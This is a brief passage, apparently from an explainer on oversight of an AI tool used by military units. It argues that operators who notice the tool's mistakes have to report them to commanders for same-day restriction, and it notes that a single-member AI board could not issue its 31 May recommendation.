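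Neither public route is fast enough to protect people in the new region. To protect them, the operators who first notice the mistakes have to tell their commanders, who can restrict the tool the same day. The public routes still matter for the next move and for other units that use the same software. If the AI board had only one member, as the nuclear board does now, it could not issue the recommendation on 31 May, and the secretary would have no deadline.
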